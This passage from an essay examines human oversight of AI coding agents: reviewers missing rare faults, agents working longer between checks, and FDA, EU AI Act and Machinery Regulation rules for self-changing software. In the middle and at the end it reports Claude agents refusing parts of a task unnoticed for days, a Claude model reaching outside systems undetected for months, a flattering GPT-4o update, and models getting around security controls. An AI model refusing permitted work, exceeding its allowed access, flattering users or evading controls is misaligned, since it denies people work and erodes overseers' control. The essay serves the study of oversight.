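People could do the checking instead, but they get worse at finding faults as faults become rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

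If code review works in a similar way, human reviewers will miss a larger share of faults as agents improve, although the total number they miss may still fall. Among 10,000 pictures, people would miss 350 tools in the first case and only 30 in the second, because there were far fewer to find. But reviewers would contribute less and less, and a company that relies on human approval as its last defence may overestimate how much protection it provides. Airports deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into the scanner's display, which keeps staff alert and shows how many they miss. Software companies could do the same with faulty pull requests, as long as they made sure none were merged.

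Yu and colleagues found declining scrutiny among reviewers of agents' code, which is consistent with this picture but doesn't prove it. Many of the earlier pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues studied had no human review. Nobody seems to have measured well how many faults people let through. Chan and colleagues note that there is little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review, and without that data a company can't estimate its oversight gap.

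People can miss problems for days even in work they are responsible for. In one case Anthropic disclosed, Claude agents refused to do parts of a task, and no operator noticed until a manual review three days later, according to a summary on Webull. Refusing is a fairly harmless way to fail, but a more harmful change of plan could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

Agents also work longer between human checks. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Newer users were less likely to give the agent full freedom, so people seem to check less as they gain experience. They may have learned when the agent can be trusted, or they may have got used to it, and we can't tell which from the length of the stretches.

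*The Pull Request Nobody Wrote* describes an agent that opens a pull request at three in the morning. Whoever reads it at nine is the last person in the loop, and the essay argues that the system's safety really depends on this reader's attention. I think this is only partly right, because somebody also chose the agent's goal and the tests, and had more time to think about them. An hour spent improving a test also affects more changes than an hour spent reading pull requests, because the test applies to every later change.

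Human judgement is still valuable for problems that no test covers. For example, some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update. But human review is of little use if the reviewers' doubts can't stop a change.

### What the law requires

The rules on medical devices are the most developed for software that changes after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to return to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That would make frequent retraining impractical. Since a 2022 law, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

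- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. The guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make.

For example, a hypothetical program might look for strokes in brain scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it for new models of scanner, provided that it still finds 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Each retraining within those limits could go ahead without a new application. Teaching the program to look for tumours would need one, because that is a different use. The FDA's staff would approve the retraining loop once, including its checker and its limits, rather than approve each retraining.

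The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. If the provider set out the expected changes in the original assessment, those changes don't count as a substantial modification and don't require a new assessment. The Act also requires providers to limit the risk that these systems will learn from their own biased output, which is a problem for any software that learns from its own use.

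The Act's human-oversight duties apply to high-risk uses such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people in charge can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The Act also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But it generally requires only that people can intervene, not that they approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people usually have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Both may still make the same mistake if they look at the same misleading photograph.

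None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives both dates.

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, an independent body must assess any machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" that performs a safety function before the machine goes on sale. Stopping a robot arm when a worker comes near is one such function. The controls of a self-evolving machine must also keep it within its defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time. These rules are stricter than any that apply to most code, but the assessment requirement covers only learning used for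 safety functions. A factory robot that learned to stack boxes faster would not need the assessment for that reason alone, as long as its safety functions didn't learn.

*The Pull Request Nobody Wrote* points out that an agent rewriting a company's live code faces no equivalent assessment, and that its limits are whatever its designer thought to include. This is true of most ordinary software. The hotel could let an agent redesign its booking form every night without approval from a regulator or an employee. Laws on privacy, payments and consumer protection would still apply to the form, but they mostly concern what the software does and not how it is changed. If the hotel used an agent to rewrite the program that ranks its job applicants, the AI Act's high-risk rules would apply to that program from December 2027.

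Companies may also have to report serious incidents, but The Next Web notes that each of the AI Act's reporting duties begins only when the company becomes aware of the incident. A Claude model reached outside systems in January 2026, and Anthropic did not become aware of it until August. OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that the company has begun publishing its own accounts of unexpected behaviour, starting with six.
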